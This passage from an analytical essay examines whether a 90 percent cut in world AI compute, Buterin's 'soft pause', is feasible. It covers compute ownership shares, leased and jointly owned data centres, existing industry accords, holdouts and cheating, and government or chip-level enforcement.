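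The laboratories' share would be larger if chips took longer to install. With a two-quarter delay, only about 12 million H100e were running, and Epoch AI's figures for that delay put the five-laboratory total at about 5.6 million, or 47 percent. Keeping the total at 6.1 million would give 51 percent, which is too high because Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running to give their laboratories.

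The five laboratories' share also depends on what counts as a laboratory's compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on machines that OpenAI probably doesn't include in its 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI thinks counting these machines could raise OpenAI's figure by as much as roughly 25 percent. Adding the full 25 percent brings the five laboratories to 41 percent of running compute.

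A narrower promise to stop only research and training would cut even less. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between that work and serving its users. If the other four split theirs the same way, stopping research and training at all five would free about 3 million H100e, or 19 percent of the compute then running. That might slow the development of new models considerably, but the chips could still be used for other work.

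Signatures from users could matter more in the future. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for the world. In an Epoch AI scenario, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and keep growing at those rates. They would double their share in about 2.5 years and use around 80 percent within five. On the same assumptions, they would reach 90 percent after a little more than five years. Epoch AI doesn't present this as a forecast, since such growth would soon require spending that the world economy may not be able to support.

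### Who can switch off a rented or shared data centre?

The share formula treats each chip as if one company controlled it. That is roughly true for most of the world's compute, but several parties have a claim on some of the largest sites.

At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Oracle could directly shut down the servers that OpenAI uses. Crusoe and Blue Owl, which own at least part of the site, could cut off the power, though they would presumably be breaking their lease. OpenAI could stop its own jobs, but Oracle could then offer the half a million H100e to somebody else. So the cut needs Oracle's signature, and OpenAI's would mainly remove the threat of a lawsuit over lost capacity.

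xAI has rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic since May 2026. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, so shutting down that capacity for a year would put $15 billion of xAI's income at risk. If Anthropic signed and xAI didn't, Anthropic could leave the machines idle and keep paying. If Anthropic ended the contract instead, xAI would get back about 280,000 H100e, which it could use for its own models or rent to another customer. If both signed, the compute would still count only once.

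Renting also creates a loophole for companies that own a lot of compute. Google agreed to rent 110,000 of xAI's GPUs from October 2026 for $920 million a month. Those chips are presumably Blackwells, which would make them equal to about 280,000 H100e. A promise by Google to switch off the chips it owns wouldn't cover them. Microsoft could use the loophole on a larger scale, since it almost certainly accounted for 72 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Unless CoreWeave signed too, Microsoft could shut down its own data centres and keep working in CoreWeave's. An agreement would have to cover the chips a company rents as well as those it owns, even though only owned chips count towards the total.

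Joint ventures make it harder to say who would have to sign. According to Epoch AI, outside investors or developers will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion data centre. Outside investors already own part of Colossus 2, although Epoch AI credits all of it to xAI. In either case, the company that operates the servers can physically turn them off, but whether its partners could stop it or claim compensation afterwards depends on the contracts. The effect on companies' shares of world compute is small so far, because Colossus 2's roughly 280,000 H100e made up 1.4 percent of the total at the end of 2025.

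Lenders may also have a say. Some companies have pledged clusters they own as collateral for loans, and they might be unable to make the payments if a shutdown cut off their income. The leased TPUs that Anthropic is due to receive are an extreme case. If Anthropic switched them off and stopped paying, another company could end up running them, so Anthropic could promise to keep them idle only for as long as it could afford the lease.

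These complications mostly affect how much a shutdown would cost and who would pay. They don't much change the list of companies physically able to carry it out, which is close to the list of owners.

### What AI companies have already signed

The most prominent recent agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump presented on 29 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page text calls on them to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the process. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

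The accord doesn't cover reducing compute. Its signatories would also be a poor starting point for a cut, because three of the six own almost none. The other three, Google, Meta and xAI, hold 25, 11.5 and 2.8 percent of the world's AI compute, or 39 percent in total. If they switched off everything, the loss would equal about five months of growth in the world's compute. If OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped using the compute they rent from companies that didn't sign, the cut would reach around 55 percent of running compute, assuming the cloud companies left those machines idle.

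Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign. Their companies own 29.5 percent of world compute, and either one could block a 90 percent cut. Their missing signatures don't mean much, though, because the accord is about frontier models. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord to Trump and then drafted it, so the list may reflect who was involved early on. The political message was also the opposite of a pause. The terms described in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) amount to pressing ahead while companies police themselves.

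An older agreement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, covers much more compute. Sixteen companies signed it at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI. Those five together owned 69 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Oracle and CoreWeave didn't sign.

| Agreement | Signatories that own a lot of compute | Their share of world compute | Cut it requires |
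|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, xAI | 69% | none |
| White House accord, 2026 | Google, Meta, xAI | 39% | none |

The Seoul text does contain a conditional promise to stop. Each company said it would set limits on acceptable risk and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. But the promise applies to a particular model, and the company chooses the limits. A company could keep the promise by abandoning one dangerous model and using the same chips for another, which wouldn't change the amount of compute running worldwide.

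Both lists unsurprisingly leave out the neoclouds and most other small owners, since the agreements are about developing frontier models and a company that only rents out chips has no models to test. But a 90 percent cut would need those companies for the last several percentage points, and nobody seems to have asked them for anything comparable.

### What happens to the compute of companies that don't sign?

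A 90 percent cut at the end of 2025 would have left about 2 million H100e with companies that hadn't signed. If their compute kept growing at the world's usual rate, they would have 6 million after one year and 18 million after two, almost as many as the whole world had before the cut.

The signatories would therefore need to own more than 90 percent of the world's compute at the start. For the total to stay 90 percent below its original level for a full year, the other owners must start with no more than a third of 10 percent, so the signatories need 96.7 percent. For two years, they need 98.9 percent. In the illustration where shares decline gradually from the largest owner to the smallest, about 64 companies would have to sign for one year and about 100 for two.

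Threefold growth may be too fast for small companies, which would have to finance it without the hyperscalers' budgets and would also need buildings and electricity. But they could get the chips, because Nvidia would need other customers if the signatories stopped buying. If Nvidia sold a tenth of its expected 2026 output to companies outside the agreement, their compute would more than double. An agreement among owners would therefore probably have to include the chip makers, even though Nvidia owns hardly any of the chips it has made.

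The signatories would also have strong reasons to cheat. Suppose Google secretly kept 5 percent of its chips running while everyone else complied. Those 250,000 H100e would make up about a ninth of all the compute still running in the world. They would also be far more valuable than before, because a 90 percent cut would make GPUs much scarcer. Epoch AI notes that tight supply had already raised GPU rental prices by about 30 percent in 2026.

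Buterin makes a version of this argument himself, where his essay criticises general attempts to slow technology down. He writes that standing still is unstable outside a totalitarian world, because whoever cheats the most gets ahead. He allows that such attempts can work for a while in some areas, such as nuclear non-proliferation.

### Would it take state force?

Coinlive, citing the news outlet PANews, reports that a critic put the objection to Buterin more bluntly, calling the soft pause naive because it would need military enforcement, which the critic said clearly wasn't going to happen. The critic thought even a moderate slowdown was unlikely.

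Laws might achieve much of the cut without military force, because companies in two countries own so much of the compute. The seven largest American owners and all Chinese owners, including the median estimate of smuggled chips, hold about 17.5 million H100e, or 87 percent of the world total. The half a million or so still needed to reach 90 percent could plausibly come from other American owners, such as Tesla, Crusoe and Lambda. If so, the American and Chinese governments could together achieve a 90 percent cut, at least on paper. Even the Chinese government would have difficulty finding and shutting down the smuggled chips.

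However, any exemption would keep the cut from reaching 90 percent. A 90 percent cut leaves only 10 percent of the world's AI compute for all holdouts, essential services and military users, and owners outside the two countries already account for most of that. The military exemptions that Buterin worries about could be large, because he expects them to cover companies that work closely with the armed forces, and several of the largest owners are big government suppliers.

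Neither the American nor the Chinese government is close to asking for a cut. Trump still supports rapid AI development. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents, but it still wasn't operating in November. That month, they were planning talks on how to warn each other about safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). In the same week, the United States and nine partners promised to work together against the smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and China objected to what it called exclusive groupings.

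Some people would use that rivalry to get China's signature. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept a limit on how many machines it runs. Buterin thinks this is risky because it combines the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power. If there must be limits, he would rather they apply equally to everyone, though he admits this would be hard to organise.

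He replied to the critic that the task is daunting, but so is almost every other proposal for dealing with powerful AI. He considers the soft pause easier than other pauses because the hardware would enforce it. Governments and companies would make the important decisions before the dangerous period began. Anyone who wanted to break the agreement later would have to manufacture new hardware, which takes months of preparation, instead of quietly flipping a few switches.

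This is a good answer to the worry about cheating, provided that the chips contain the control mechanism. It also requires fewer signatures, because Nvidia, AMD and Google designed about 92 percent of the compute that existed at the end of 2025. Those three companies could do what would otherwise take dozens of owners. Their customers wouldn't have to promise anything, and inspectors could check the hardware at random.

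The mechanism would take time to spread, because it can't be added to the chips already in data centres. If every new chip had it from tomorrow and the world's compute kept tripling each year, it would cover two thirds of the total after one year and 90 percent after about 2.1 years, or 2.4 years at the slower growth rate Epoch AI has measured more recently. An emergency cut of 90 percent before then would still need the cooperation of companies that own older chips.
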